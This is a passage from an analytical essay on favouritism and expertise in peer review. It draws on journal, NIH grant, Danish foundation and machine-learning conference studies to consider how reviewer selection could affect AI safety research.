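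Reviewers at distance 2 may also have more at stake than the argument assumes. Two people who share a co-author may have trained in the same laboratory at different times or be planning a project together. A reviewer may also want to please the shared co-author. Dondio and colleagues found that the distance between network neighbours shrank faster after peer review than chance would predict, so some people who look unconnected at the time of review may already be on the way to working together. A recusal rule based on past papers would miss these personal ties, but a broader one could in principle cover them.

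The gap at distance 2 is therefore probably real, and recusing co-authors would not remove it. It is less certain how much of the gap comes from shared scientific views, because Teplitskiy and colleagues inferred the schools from the network rather than observing them. A more direct test would be to classify reviewers by their methods and positions, then compare reviewers from the authors' school with others at the same distance.

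### An economics journal with a different pattern

Carrell, Figlio and Lusher (2023), in *Clubs and Networks in Economic Reviewing*, used co-authorship distance to study nearly 8,000 submissions to the Journal of Human Resources, a selective economics journal whose reviewers also saw authors' names. Like Teplitskiy and colleagues, Carrell and colleagues compared reviewers of the same paper, but they also adjusted for each reviewer's general leniency. They counted any recommendation short of outright rejection as positive.

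Direct co-authors were 9.6 percentage points more likely to give a positive recommendation than the baseline group, reviewers at distance 4 or more. Reviewers at distance 2 were 2.0 points less likely than the baseline group, with a margin of error of about 5 points, and those at distance 3 were no different from it. A gap as large as the one at PLOS ONE, about a tenth of a standard deviation, would be about 5 points on this scale, which is outside that margin. When Carrell and colleagues measured distance to the closest author, as in the neuroscience study, they again found a bonus for co-authors but none at distance 2, although these estimates were much less precise.

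This is the pattern we would expect from nepotism, and it suggests that recusing co-authors would work better at this journal than at PLOS ONE. It does not necessarily contradict the neuroscience result, because Teplitskiy and colleagues warned that their findings might not carry over to fields with a more uniform approach to research, such as economics. AI safety seems closer to neuroscience in this respect, because its schools disagree about what counts as evidence.

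Even in economics, other kinds of closeness seemed to matter. Reviewers were 6.2 points more likely to be positive about an author from their own doctoral programme, and 3.7 points more likely if the two had ever been colleagues. The evidence for both effects is fairly weak, but a rule that recuses only co-authors would miss most of these ties. People who trained in the same department may favour each other out of loyalty or because they learned the same methods, and we can't tell which from these data.

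Authors' advantage with the journal's editors did decline gradually with distance. Compared with authors at distance 4 or more, an editor's co-authors (distance 1) were 26.5 percentage points more likely to have their paper sent to reviewers after the first screening. The advantage was 13.7 points at distance 2 and 7.4 points at distance 3. Only one editor screened each paper, so Carrell and colleagues could not compare two editors' views of the same work, and some of the advantage may reflect better papers. But accepted papers by authors at distance 1 or 2 later received fewer citations than others the same editor accepted, which suggests that the editor had set a lower bar for them. Recusing reviewers would not change this, because editors screen papers before reviewers see them.

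Carrell and colleagues found no sign that editors gave less weight to favourable reports from reviewers with a connection to the author. If anything, editors were more likely to follow such reports.

### Reviewers whom the authors suggested

Authors can also influence who reviews their papers by suggesting reviewers. *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably* (Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) studied these reviewers using nearly the same PLOS ONE data. Authors typically suggested about three, and editors could invite them or find others. Suggested reviewers wrote about 24% of the reviews.

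When a suggested reviewer and one the editor chose judged the same manuscript, the suggested reviewer scored it 0.22 points higher on average. This is about as large as the gap between co-authors and the 3+ group in the regression. The table shows how often the journal accepted manuscripts with different panels.

| Who suggested the reviewers | Manuscripts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Editor only | 4,556 | 67% |
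| Some by the editor, some by the authors | 2,596 | 79% |
| Authors only | 762 | 89% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 22 percentage points, which Acuna and colleagues round to 20 in their abstract. Because the rows contain different manuscripts, the gap cannot cleanly estimate the effect of suggesting reviewers. Editors may have relied on authors' suggestions more often for papers that looked sound, or in specialties where most experts already agreed with the approach. Acuna and colleagues checked whether senior authors got more of their suggested reviewers and found no sign of it, but this rules out only one alternative explanation. The 0.22-point difference on the same manuscript is better evidence of favouritism.

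Authors could also name people they did not want as reviewers. Editors nearly always respected these requests, but 42 manuscripts were reviewed both by someone the authors had opposed and by a reviewer the editor had chosen. The opposed reviewers gave scores 0.80 points lower, which is most of the gap between one recommendation and the next. The sample is small, but it suggests that authors can predict who will dislike their work. Either a rival school of thought or a personal feud would explain this.

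Authors' suggestions of reviewers may account for part of the effect of distance, since Teplitskiy and colleagues did not control for them. The correlation between suggestion and distance implies that the share of reviewers suggested by authors fell by about 19 percentage points with each step away from the authors. Since suggested reviewers gave a bonus of 0.22 points, this would account for about 0.04 of the roughly 0.11 points of difference per step. That part would still be favouritism, but PLOS ONE could remove it without recusing anybody by not taking authors' suggestions, and it stopped taking them in 2014.

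Relying on reviewers chosen by editors did not obviously make reviewing slower or worse. Suggested reviewers were less likely to accept an invitation (46% compared with 59%) and returned their reports no faster. Editors rated their reports slightly lower, though the editors knew which reviewers they had chosen themselves. Suggestions probably help most by saving editors time looking for reviewers, but Acuna and colleagues had no data on this. They think suggestions may still be useful in niche areas where editors struggle to find suitable reviewers, and much of AI safety fits that description.

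### Choosing reviewers from different clusters

Teplitskiy and colleagues propose that editors and funders recruit reviewers from different co-authorship clusters, meaning groups of researchers who publish mainly with one another. For finished papers, they think the choice is more often between two equally good experts, one from the authors' school who will tend to be positive and one from outside it who will tend to be negative, than between expertise and avoiding bias, as people usually worry. A panel with both would let the editor see the disagreement, though each reviewer would keep their leaning. Outsiders are also more likely to notice assumptions that everyone in the authors' school takes for granted, and to explain how much the conclusions depend on them.

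The proposal is practical because an editor can find clusters from public records, without asking reviewers which school they belong to. Assignment software could automate much of this. Acuna and colleagues report that software matched reviewers to submissions for a 2015 neuroscience conference, and that these reviewers were as competent on the topic as reviewers chosen by people, and more confident in their scores. Requiring each paper's reviewers to come from at least two clusters would be a small change to such software.

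Teplitskiy and colleagues did not test whether mixed panels make better decisions. Clusters are only a rough guide to schools, since two groups that never publish together may still share the same methods and assumptions. And if outsiders are too harsh, rather than insiders too generous, a mixed panel could reject good work that a panel of insiders would have accepted. A journal could test mixed panels by assigning some papers to them at random and recording what each panel recommended. Because PLOS ONE accepts most submissions, it could then check whether the results held up in many of the papers that outsiders had wanted to reject.

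## Medical grants in the United States: what is lost when informed reviewers are excluded

Grant reviewers have to guess how a plan will turn out, so losing a specialist may harm grant review more than journal review. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, used NIH grant decisions to weigh that loss against specialists' favouritism. Reviewers were more biased about projects in their own area but also better informed about them. Li concluded that seeking impartial reviewers might make funding decisions worse. Most of the detailed figures come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013).

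### Reviewers who had cited the applicant

The draft covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the R01, NIH's main grant for individual research projects. The average grant was worth $1.7 million. A typical committee had 15 to 30 permanent members serving four-year terms and 10 to 20 temporary members. Up to three members read each application closely and gave it initial scores. The weakest third to half went no further. The whole committee discussed the others and voted, and NIH then awarded grants almost entirely in order of score.

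Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH's conflict rules already excluded co-authors, advisers and colleagues, so any bias Li found remained despite recusal.

Strong applicants are likely to have more reviewers who cite them, so what looks like favouritism in a simple comparison could be quality. Li avoided this problem by using the difference between permanent and temporary members. Permanent members have more influence because they usually read eight to ten applications closely, compared with one or two for a temporary member, and must attend every discussion. But the two groups have similar scientific records, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

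Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. For example, one applicant might have been cited by two permanent reviewers and another by two temporary ones. The reviewers who cited the first applicant have more influence, but the first applicant's proposal is probably no better.

Teplitskiy and colleagues report that in the published version of Li's study, each additional permanent member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by 2.2%. That would be about half a percentage point if the average chance was 21.4%, as in the draft. The draft's estimate was 3.1%, or 0.7 percentage points. With controls only for applicants' backgrounds, publications and past grants, it would have been 1.5 points, so about half of that apparent advantage probably reflected quality.

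### Separating bias from expertise

A biased reviewer helps related applicants whatever their quality, whereas a well-informed reviewer helps the good ones and hurts the bad ones. Li estimated both effects together with an equation that, in simplified form, is:

chance of funding = a + b × (number of related permanent members) + c × quality × (1 if any permanent member is related, otherwise 0) + d × quality + controls

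Here b measures bias, and c measures how much more the committee responds to quality when a permanent member knows the applicant's work. The controls include the total number of related reviewers.

Li needed a measure of quality that also worked for rejected proposals. R01 applicants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and many publish it even if NIH turns them down. Li therefore counted how often other researchers cited the papers that an applicant published on the proposal's topic within a year of the review. Those papers came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them.

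In the draft, bias raised the chance of funding by 0.5 percentage points for each related permanent member, about as much as 73 extra citations would have. Expertise also made committees about 60% more responsive to quality when a permanent member knew the work. A further 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for an applicant whom a permanent member had cited, compared with 0.67 points for one whom no permanent member had cited.

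Li then simulated what NIH would have funded if committees had treated related applicants like unrelated ones, which removes both the bias and the extra information. In the simulation, about 2.7% of the applications changed status, and the funded research produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and papers. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) presents a loss of about 3% as the result of excluding closely linked reviewers.

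The simulation, however, only approximates exclusion. It keeps the same committees and subtracts the estimated effects, whereas a real ban would bring in new reviewers, who might know more or less than the simulation implies. The net benefit of expertise is also small, and the published abstract says only that it "weakly" dominates the cost of bias. The differences between committees were much larger. In the worst quarter to third of them, better applications were less likely to win funding.

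Citations are a flawed measure of quality when the concern is favouritism between schools of thought. A large school has more members to cite its work, so a committee that favours it may appear good at spotting quality. Li's comparison of applicants with equal numbers of related reviewers reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The simulation also leaves out research that people don't propose because they expect a hostile panel. Li, interviewed by Love in *When the Experts Are Biased*, pointed out that researchers who expect bias against their field may put less effort into their work and their applications. This could matter a good deal for a small school of thought, even if the specialists on the panel make better decisions about the proposals they receive.

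### Harsher scores from specialists

Li's reviewers knew whose proposals they were reading and discussed them as a committee. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at a US medical school that avoided both complications. The school invited short research proposals on endocrine-related disease (disorders of the hormone system), offering $2,500 for each of the best 12 and a chance at $1 million of seed grants in a second round. It received 150 proposals, each from a single author.

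Boudreau and colleagues recruited 142 of the school's researchers as evaluators. About a third had published on the disease, another third had not but had written papers with someone who had, and the rest had no link to the area. Each evaluator scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which gave 2,130 scores, or about 14 per proposal. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, and the applicants did not know who the evaluators were.

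Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to an evaluator's own research by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's past papers. The keywords came from a standard medical index, and a professional librarian assigned them to the proposals.

Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals that were closer to their own expertise. After adjusting for each evaluator's general leniency and for differences between proposals, the closest evaluators scored proposals 0.86 points lower than the most distant ones did, with a margin of error of about 0.65 points either way. This gap is about half the typical variation in scores that remained after the same adjustments, which was 1.7 points.

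Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more about a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are problems, since anyone can see what a proposal promises. They found neither of the patterns that would be expected if specialists were marking down their competitors: an especially strong effect among the closest evaluators, or a difference between junior and senior ones.

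Ranking the proposals by only the closest specialists' scores moved them by an average of 32 places out of 150. Some of this must be noise, because fewer people contribute to the ranking. But when Boudreau and colleagues corrected for some of the specialists' individual quirks, the specialists' ranking of the best proposals moved further from the wider group's. This suggests that the specialists noticed real differences that others missed.

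Evidence from other settings is weaker. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020), a study of astronomy proposals, cites work by Gallo and colleagues on 1,044 grant reviewers, in which those who considered themselves more expert tended to be harsher. The astronomy data showed at most a marginal sign of the same pattern.

### Sharing a topic and sharing a school

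Even if reviewers favour their own school of thought, specialists may be harsher than other reviewers on proposals in their area, because researchers who share a topic may disagree about how to study it. Someone who has never worked on a problem is unlikely to have strong views about the right method.

Suppose two schools of equal size work on a topic, and outsiders would give a proposal 6.0 out of ten. Specialists from the applicant's school give it 6.5, and specialists from the rival school give it 4.5. The specialists' average is 5.5, so they look harsher than the outsiders, even though the applicant's school rates the proposal two points higher than the rival school does.

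Keywords cannot distinguish these two groups of specialists. Two AI safety researchers who both study deception by AI systems would have similar keywords, even if one relied on experiments with current models and the other thought little could be learned about future models from such experiments. Boudreau and colleagues treat favouritism towards a school of thought as a form of self-interest, and they count the specialists' low scores as evidence against it. That inference is sound only if most specialists on a topic belong to the same school.

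Li's measure, citation links, is probably closer to measuring a shared school of thought, because researchers mostly cite work they find useful, though they also cite work to criticise it. Co-authorship is probably closer still, since people seldom write papers with those whose methods they reject. This could explain why closeness in topic lowered scores in the experiment, while citation links raised the chance of funding at NIH and co-authorship links raised scores at PLOS ONE.

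Hidden names and independent scoring could also explain the difference between the experiment and NIH. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that applicants who cite committee members may be unusual, but this cannot explain Li's result, because Li counted reviewers' citations of applicants. A funder could help settle the question by recording each reviewer's school as well as topic, then assigning proposals at random.

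### Newer evidence from a Danish foundation

*Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) uses the scores that individual reviewers gave before they met, which Li did not have. It covers 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder of medical research, between 2012 and 2018. About three committee members scored each proposal, and the foundation excluded anyone with a conflict of interest.

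Franzoni and colleagues used a language model to compare each proposal's text with the reviewer's publications, and defined experts as the reviewers in the closest quarter of reviewer-proposal pairs. They split the scores into five ranks. For experts, each step down in rank was associated with 63% fewer citations for the research that followed. Other reviewers' scores did not significantly predict any of the study's four outcomes. This supports Li's finding that expertise improves judgement, and suggests the benefit may be large.

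The experts also seemed to be biased. They gave slightly better scores on average than other reviewers, and they made their worst errors on the proposals they rated highest, which often did less well than they had predicted. A preference for novel research did not seem to explain this. Franzoni and colleagues suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own area or promote it strategically, but they did not test either idea.

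The Danish experts were therefore more generous than other reviewers, while the specialists in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment were harsher. The two studies measured closeness in similar ways, so the difference may come from the setting. The Danish reviewers judged the applicants' qualifications as well as their ideas. The foundation's staff also chose which proposals they read, so experts may have received different proposals than other reviewers did.

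Franzoni and colleagues could also observe results only for funded proposals. They used a statistical correction that assumes a reviewer's workload affects which proposals win funding but not how well the research turns out. Their finding that experts' low scores were accurate relies on proposals that the foundation funded despite those scores.

Randomly assigning proposals to reviewers would remove some of these doubts. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance* was designed to do this and compare the prediction errors of reviewers with more and less relevant expertise. The experiment was registered to run from December 15, 2025 to January 31, 2026.

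### When a biased expert beats an unbiased outsider

These studies suggest that a funder often has to choose between a reviewer who knows more and one who is less biased. If a panel averages its members' scores, and their individual errors are independent, then:

expected squared error = bias² + noise variance ÷ number of reviewers

Bias here is an error that all reviewers share, such as giving their own school higher scores than it deserves, and noise is error that differs from one reviewer to the next. Averaging more scores reduces noise but not bias.

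In an invented example, an informed reviewer has a bias of 0.2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, while an outsider has no bias but noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The informed reviewer's expected squared error is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, and the outsider's is 0.64, so a funder that can consult only one person should choose the informed reviewer. The table shows what happens in larger panels.

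| Number of reviewers | Informed panel, shared bias of 0.2 | Unbiased panel of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.290 | 0.640 |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.032 |

The unbiased panel does better with ten or more reviewers. If the bias were 0.4, three reviewers would be enough, and if it were 0.1, the panel would need 40 or more.

The assumption that outsiders are noisier is also questionable. Boudreau and colleagues found that distant evaluators' scores varied no more than specialists' scores. If both groups were equally noisy, an unbiased panel would do better at every size. But outsiders can agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all miss the same flaw, and the Danish results suggest that they do miss important things.

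Outsiders may also be biased. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's account of research funding, argues that strict conflict rules in specialised fields push panels towards reviewers who work far from the topic, and that these reviewers then rely on surface signals such as the polish of a proposal or the prestige of the applicants. The account offers no measurements, but the shared bias it describes is plausible. If outsiders also had a shared bias of 0.2, the informed panel in the example would do better than the outsiders at every panel size.

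### Small panels in a small field

Few panels have ten independent reviewers. The Danish foundation used about three per proposal, and although an NIH committee may have 30 members, at most three of them read an application closely before the discussion. An AI safety funder is unlikely to have more. According to the calculation, panels this small should keep informed reviewers unless their bias is fairly large, above about 0.36 for a panel of three. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants in AI safety, has made a similar argument based on expertise.

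This supports a narrow recusal rule. A co-author or close friend should step aside because their bias may well be above the threshold. Someone who merely works on the same topic probably should not, especially if the only replacements know little about it.

However, the calculation covers a single decision, and a funder makes many. Suppose that panels of three judge 100 proposals from the same school. If the reviewers are informed members of that school, they will overrate its proposals by about 0.2 on average, however many they judge. If they are unbiased outsiders, their errors mostly cancel out, and their average rating across all 100 proposals is typically off by about 0.05. The informed panels judge each proposal more accurately but still steer money towards their own school. That may be the more serious error for a funder dividing its budget between rival approaches to AI safety.

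A panel can avoid much of this dilemma by including informed reviewers from rival schools. Suppose one reviewer has a bias of +0.2 and the other a bias of −0.2, each with noise of 0.5. The biases cancel, and the pair's expected squared error is 0.125, compared with 0.165 for two informed reviewers from the applicant's school and 0.320 for two unbiased outsiders. The mixed pair also has no lasting bias towards either school. In practice, the two biases will rarely cancel exactly, and a small field may not have an informed rival who is free to review.

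The biases may also stop cancelling out once the reviewers see each other's scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities could revise their scores for 97 projects after seeing other evaluators' scores. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. Whether the other evaluators came from a similar field made no measurable difference. A hostile rival could therefore lower a panel's score more than a friendly specialist could raise it. A funder can guard against this by collecting the scores independently and averaging them before any discussion.

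## AI safety papers at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning conferences collect each reviewer's score before the reviewers see one another's reports, hide authors' names, and use software to look for conflicts of interest. These steps should remove much of the advantage a paper gets when a reviewer has ties to its authors. But the software also looks for reviewers whose own work resembles the submission, and many of them will come from the authors' part of the field.

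### How conferences screen and match reviewers

NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) organise their reviewing through OpenReview, a website where every author and reviewer keeps a profile. In its *Main Track Handbook*, NeurIPS (2026) treats two people as conflicted if they have shared an employer or university, or written an original research article together, in the past three years. Relatives, people in a close personal relationship, and doctoral students and their advisers also count as conflicted, with no stated time limit. ICML identifies co-authors from the publications in each profile, so people don't have to declare them separately.

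NeurIPS's conflict checks should catch more ties than the Swedish council did when it relied on members to report their own conflicts. But two people who last published together four years ago can still review each other's papers, and NeurIPS does not count joint perspective pieces as conflicts. The checks also depend on accurate profiles, so NeurIPS may reject a paper without reviewing it if an author's profile is out of date.

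All three conferences hide authors' names from reviewers but let authors post preprints, public versions of their papers that show their names. NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers not to search for preprints. ICML acknowledges that a reviewer may have already seen the paper and know who wrote it, which is more likely in a small specialty where researchers read each other's work.

To match papers with reviewers, software gives each pair an affinity score, which measures how well the paper fits the expertise shown in the reviewer's publications. At ICML these scores influence which papers reviewers see when they bid, or say which papers they would like to review. The conference then assigns papers using the bids and the scores.

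Most reviewers are also authors. ICLR 2027 requires at least one reviewer from nearly every submission, and anyone with three or more submissions must review at least six papers. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,385 conference participants and found that 79% had recently been both author and reviewer. So most of the people available to review papers on a topic are also submitting papers on it.

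### Why matching can favour the authors' cluster

Suppose a conference has 20,000 reviewers, and 30 of them belong to the authors' school of thought. If the conference chose reviewers at random, the authors would almost never get one of the 30. Now suppose the software draws three reviewers from the 50 whose work is most similar to the paper, and those 50 include all 30. On average, 60% of the paper's reviewers will come from the authors' school. If the conflict rules exclude ten of the 30, the share falls only to 50%, because 20 of the remaining 40 candidates still belong to the school. These numbers are invented, but they show how a conference could catch every conflict and still send most papers to sympathetic reviewers.

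Bidding could strengthen the effect, because reviewers tend to ask for papers that interest them. It also lets friends find each other's papers, and NeurIPS says a few reviewers have bid deceptively to help authors they were secretly cooperating with.

A conference could avoid these problems by choosing reviewers who know little about the topic. ACL Rolling Review, in *Declaring A Conflict Of Interest*, considered this for the language-technology papers it handles and concluded that it would produce bad reviews. Li found the same trade-off in medical grants, but a conference makes it through software settings that apply to thousands of papers at once.

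*Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022) describes a less drastic option, a matching system that applies a penalty when two reviewers of the same paper have published together and a smaller one when they share a co-author. It also tries to avoid assigning two reviewers to each other's papers when each has bid on the other's. The penalties only cover ties between reviewers, so a reviewer can still be close to the authors. But they make it harder for one closely connected group to supply all of a paper's reviewers, which is similar to what Teplitskiy and colleagues proposed for journals.

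Reviewers who work on a paper's topic may still reject its methods, and papers from a small school of thought are especially likely to get such reviewers. If only five people at a conference work on agent foundations and three are conflicted, the reviewer-assignment software will have to assign game theorists or reinforcement learning researchers.

NeurIPS recognises part of this problem in its handbook, where it tells area chairs that unfashionable subjects "should be treated fairly but often aren't", to the benefit of mainstream approaches, and asks them to counter any bias they notice. However, area chairs may share the bias. In 2026 NeurIPS tried to give each area chair papers from a single subject so that they would apply consistent standards. This probably helps them understand the papers, but it also gives each one more influence over a subject. In *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*,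 Mao (2026) thought that papers from the same laboratory had kept arriving over several years and at several conferences. This is one person's impression, but matching papers to area chairs by topic is likely to produce such repeated encounters.

### Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics

The effect of matching depends partly on how separate the clusters are. Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, but not between schools within AI safety. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

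Roytburg and Miller labelled a paper pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, which included "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", and pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, which included "algorithmic bias". They labelled all other papers mixed. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers in the collection. The network analysis left out authors with only one paper, who were 78% of the total.

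Homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people from the same group, was 83.1%. It would have been about 51% if the pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen partners at random. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

The difference from 51% is large, but there is reason to doubt its exact size. Half of the authors in the network were mixed, yet the three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration counted was between people on definite sides. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side, and they do not explain which.

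The labels also create some of the homophily. When two people write a paper together, both take on its keywords, so their labels become more alike even if they chose each other for unrelated reasons. Under the strict definition, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never have co-written a paper, because it would have made at least one of them mixed. The network analysis must have used a looser definition, since it found such collaborations. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling does not correct for this effect, because it breaks the connection between authors' labels and their joint papers.

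Roytburg and Miller's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics communities to 5% of papers, but their results give the figure for authors instead. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4%, so this concentration mostly reflects a few prolific authors connecting the whole network and is only weak evidence about the divide between safety and ethics.

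Researchers with collaborators in two research communities may be the best people to judge a paper that draws on both, but they also have the most co-authors and so the most conflicts of interest. Conflict rules will exclude them more often than they exclude specialists who work with a few colleagues.

Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with mixed review panels. Their data support this only indirectly, because they cover co-authorship, not peer review. The data also cannot show whether agent foundations, interpretability and empirical alignment form separate clusters, since a paper from any of the three could count as pure safety.

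### What the PLOS ONE pattern would predict

In neuroscience reviews at PLOS ONE, scores fell by about 0.11 points with each step of co-authorship distance between reviewer and author. No published study seems to have measured this distance for AI safety papers or tested whether it affects their scores. If the neuroscience result holds there too, more distant reviewers would give AI safety papers lower scores.

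Recusal at a conference removes recent co-authors, so the most relevant gap is between reviewers at distance 2 and those further away. At PLOS ONE this gap was 0.088 points, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimated that the variance of first-round ratings at ICLR 2025 was 2.05 among reviewers of the same paper and 0.49 between papers, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for a single rating. A gap of a tenth of a standard deviation would be about 0.16 points on ICLR's ten-point scale.

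The average of four ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.0. If ICLR accepted the 32% of papers with the highest averages, roughly as it did in 2024 and 2025, the bonus would affect papers of typical quality as follows.

| Reviewers at distance 2, out of four | Predicted rise in average rating | Predicted chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.04 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 35% |
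| 4 | 0.16 | 38% |

These are predictions. Given the uncertainty in the PLOS ONE estimate alone, the last figure could be anywhere from 33% to 43%. The effect could also disappear, as it did at distance 2 in the economics journal that Carrell and colleagues studied. Hiding authors' names might reduce the effect by making it harder for reviewers to recognise friends of friends.

However, the effect could be larger than at PLOS ONE, because NeurIPS also asks reviewers to score significance and originality. Conferences must reject most papers, so when reviewers favour papers from one school, other authors lose places.

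It is also unclear how many reviewers of AI safety papers are at distance 2. In Roytburg and Miller's network, only 4.1% of pairs of safety researchers were within three steps of each other. But the network omits preprints and papers on other subjects, so many researchers must be closer than it suggests. Matching reviewers to papers by topic will also select closer pairs than random choice would.

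A small bonus could matter more under ICLR's latest rules. Arbuzov and colleagues found that papers submitted for 2027 had only about three reviews each, on a scale with four levels instead of six. In their simulation of that conference, 21% of papers had an average rating exactly at the acceptance cutoff. If one reviewer of such a paper had chosen the next level up, the paper would have been accepted outright instead of depending on a tie-break. They also estimated that two independent readings of the same paper would have a correlation of 0.19, so nobody could detect a bonus of this size from the reviews of a few papers.

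Conference organisers could detect favouritism across thousands of reviews. They already have the reviewers' identities, publications, bids and scores, and could publish the average effect of reviewer–author distance on scores without naming anyone. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so it could also randomly vary how close reviewers are to authors. To study AI safety separately, it would also need to label papers and reviewers by school of thought.

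### The same score, but different chances of acceptance

A school could also benefit after the reviews are in, when area chairs interpret the scores. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into topics based on their text, then compared acceptance rates for papers with nearly the same average score.

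The most striking contrast was among papers with a score of about 5. Conferences accepted 52.6% of these papers in the five topics with the highest acceptance rates, compared with 6.6% in the five with the lowest. This eightfold difference comes from picking the extremes out of 55 topics. The figures also combine six years in which the score needed for acceptance changed, so a topic could look favoured because most of its papers came from years when a 5 was good enough.

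The figures for 2026 alone are a better guide. Among papers with the same score, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.2 percentage points, and the gap between topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.3 points. Much of this could be chance. If each topic had about 80 papers at that score and an acceptance rate of about 30%, similar to the pooled data, random variation would produce gaps of about 5 and 13 points even if every topic faced the same standard.

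Topic does seem to have some effect. Xu and colleagues also fitted a model that let the relationship between score and acceptance vary by year. Adding the topics improved its predictions by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.028). Controlling for reviewers' confidence, their disagreements and the length of their reviews did not weaken the result.

Xu and colleagues say that this does not show unfairness. Reviewers in one topic may be more generous than those in another, in which case area chairs should require higher scores in that topic. Suppose members of a close-knit school give one another's papers an extra half point, and the area chair knows this and discounts it. The school's papers will then have a lower acceptance rate than others with the same score, because the area chair has corrected for favouritism. If they were accepted at the same rate as others with the same score,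 that could mean nobody had corrected for it.

The study also does not report results for AI safety as a whole. One of the three official categories that did worst in 2024 covered societal questions and fairness, but Xu and colleagues warn that its definition may have been ambiguous. In 2026, fast-growing topics, such as using language models as judges, had a higher acceptance rate than established topics that were growing slowly or shrinking (32.5% compared with 24.6%), although the two groups' median scores were nearly the same. The fast-growing topics may have had better papers, but if area chairs favour such topics, empirical work on current language models should benefit more than agent foundations.

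Some evidence suggests that conferences can reduce differences of this kind. Xu and colleagues report that ACL 2023, a language-technology conference, deliberately matched reviewers with the type of contribution a paper made, and that an earlier disadvantage for unusual types did not reappear. NeurIPS now asks authors to say whether a paper is mainly theoretical, reports a negative result or tests a risky new idea, among other options, and gives reviewers guidance on judging each type. This might help an agent-foundations paper that has a proof but no experiment.

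### Visible names and AI reviewers

Reviewers can find out who wrote a paper if it has been posted as a preprint. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of this in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, using more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026. They treated a paper as open if a preprint had appeared on arXiv before review began, and as blind if none appeared until after the decisions. Of the papers that received a decision, 38% were open and 49% were blind, and they excluded the rest.

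Zhao and colleagues measured reputation mainly by ranking institutions in ten tiers and averaging the tiers of each paper's authors. Each step up in this average was associated with a rating 0.071 points higher for open papers and 0.050 points higher for blind ones. The difference of 0.021 was statistically significant and amounts to about 0.19 points between the top and bottom tiers. When they used only the first author's institution, the difference was a third as large and could easily have been due to chance.

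About 70% of the association was therefore present among the blind papers. Some of this probably reflects better work from stronger institutions, and some may come from reviewers who guessed who wrote the papers. The remaining 30% is not a reliable measure of bias, since authors who post preprints may differ from those who don't. Zhao and colleagues regard it as an upper limit on the effect of visible reputation. The association was strongest for papers near the borderline, where a small change in score can affect the decision.

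In November 2025, a fault in OpenReview exposed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, about 45% of the total, according to Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*. Reports of attempts to bribe and intimidate reviewers followed. Anonymity protects reviewers as well as authors. A reviewer in a small field who expects to be identified may hesitate to criticise someone influential, even if they have no tie that a conflict rule would cover.

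The leak could also have blurred Zhao and colleagues' comparison if reviewers changed their scores after learning who wrote the supposedly blind papers. Zhao and colleagues describe their ratings as final, but Arbuzov and colleagues say the public scores for 2026 come from a rollback and treat them as first-round ratings. If Arbuzov and colleagues are right, the leak probably had little effect on the scores.

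Zhao and colleagues asked five AI models to review 600 of the submissions to separate reputation from quality. Each model rated each paper once with no information about the author and three times with different descriptions of the author. These descriptions ranged from "a less established researcher with limited prior publications" to a well-known senior researcher with more than 100,000 citations. In the main version of the experiment, the models saw only the abstract and introduction.

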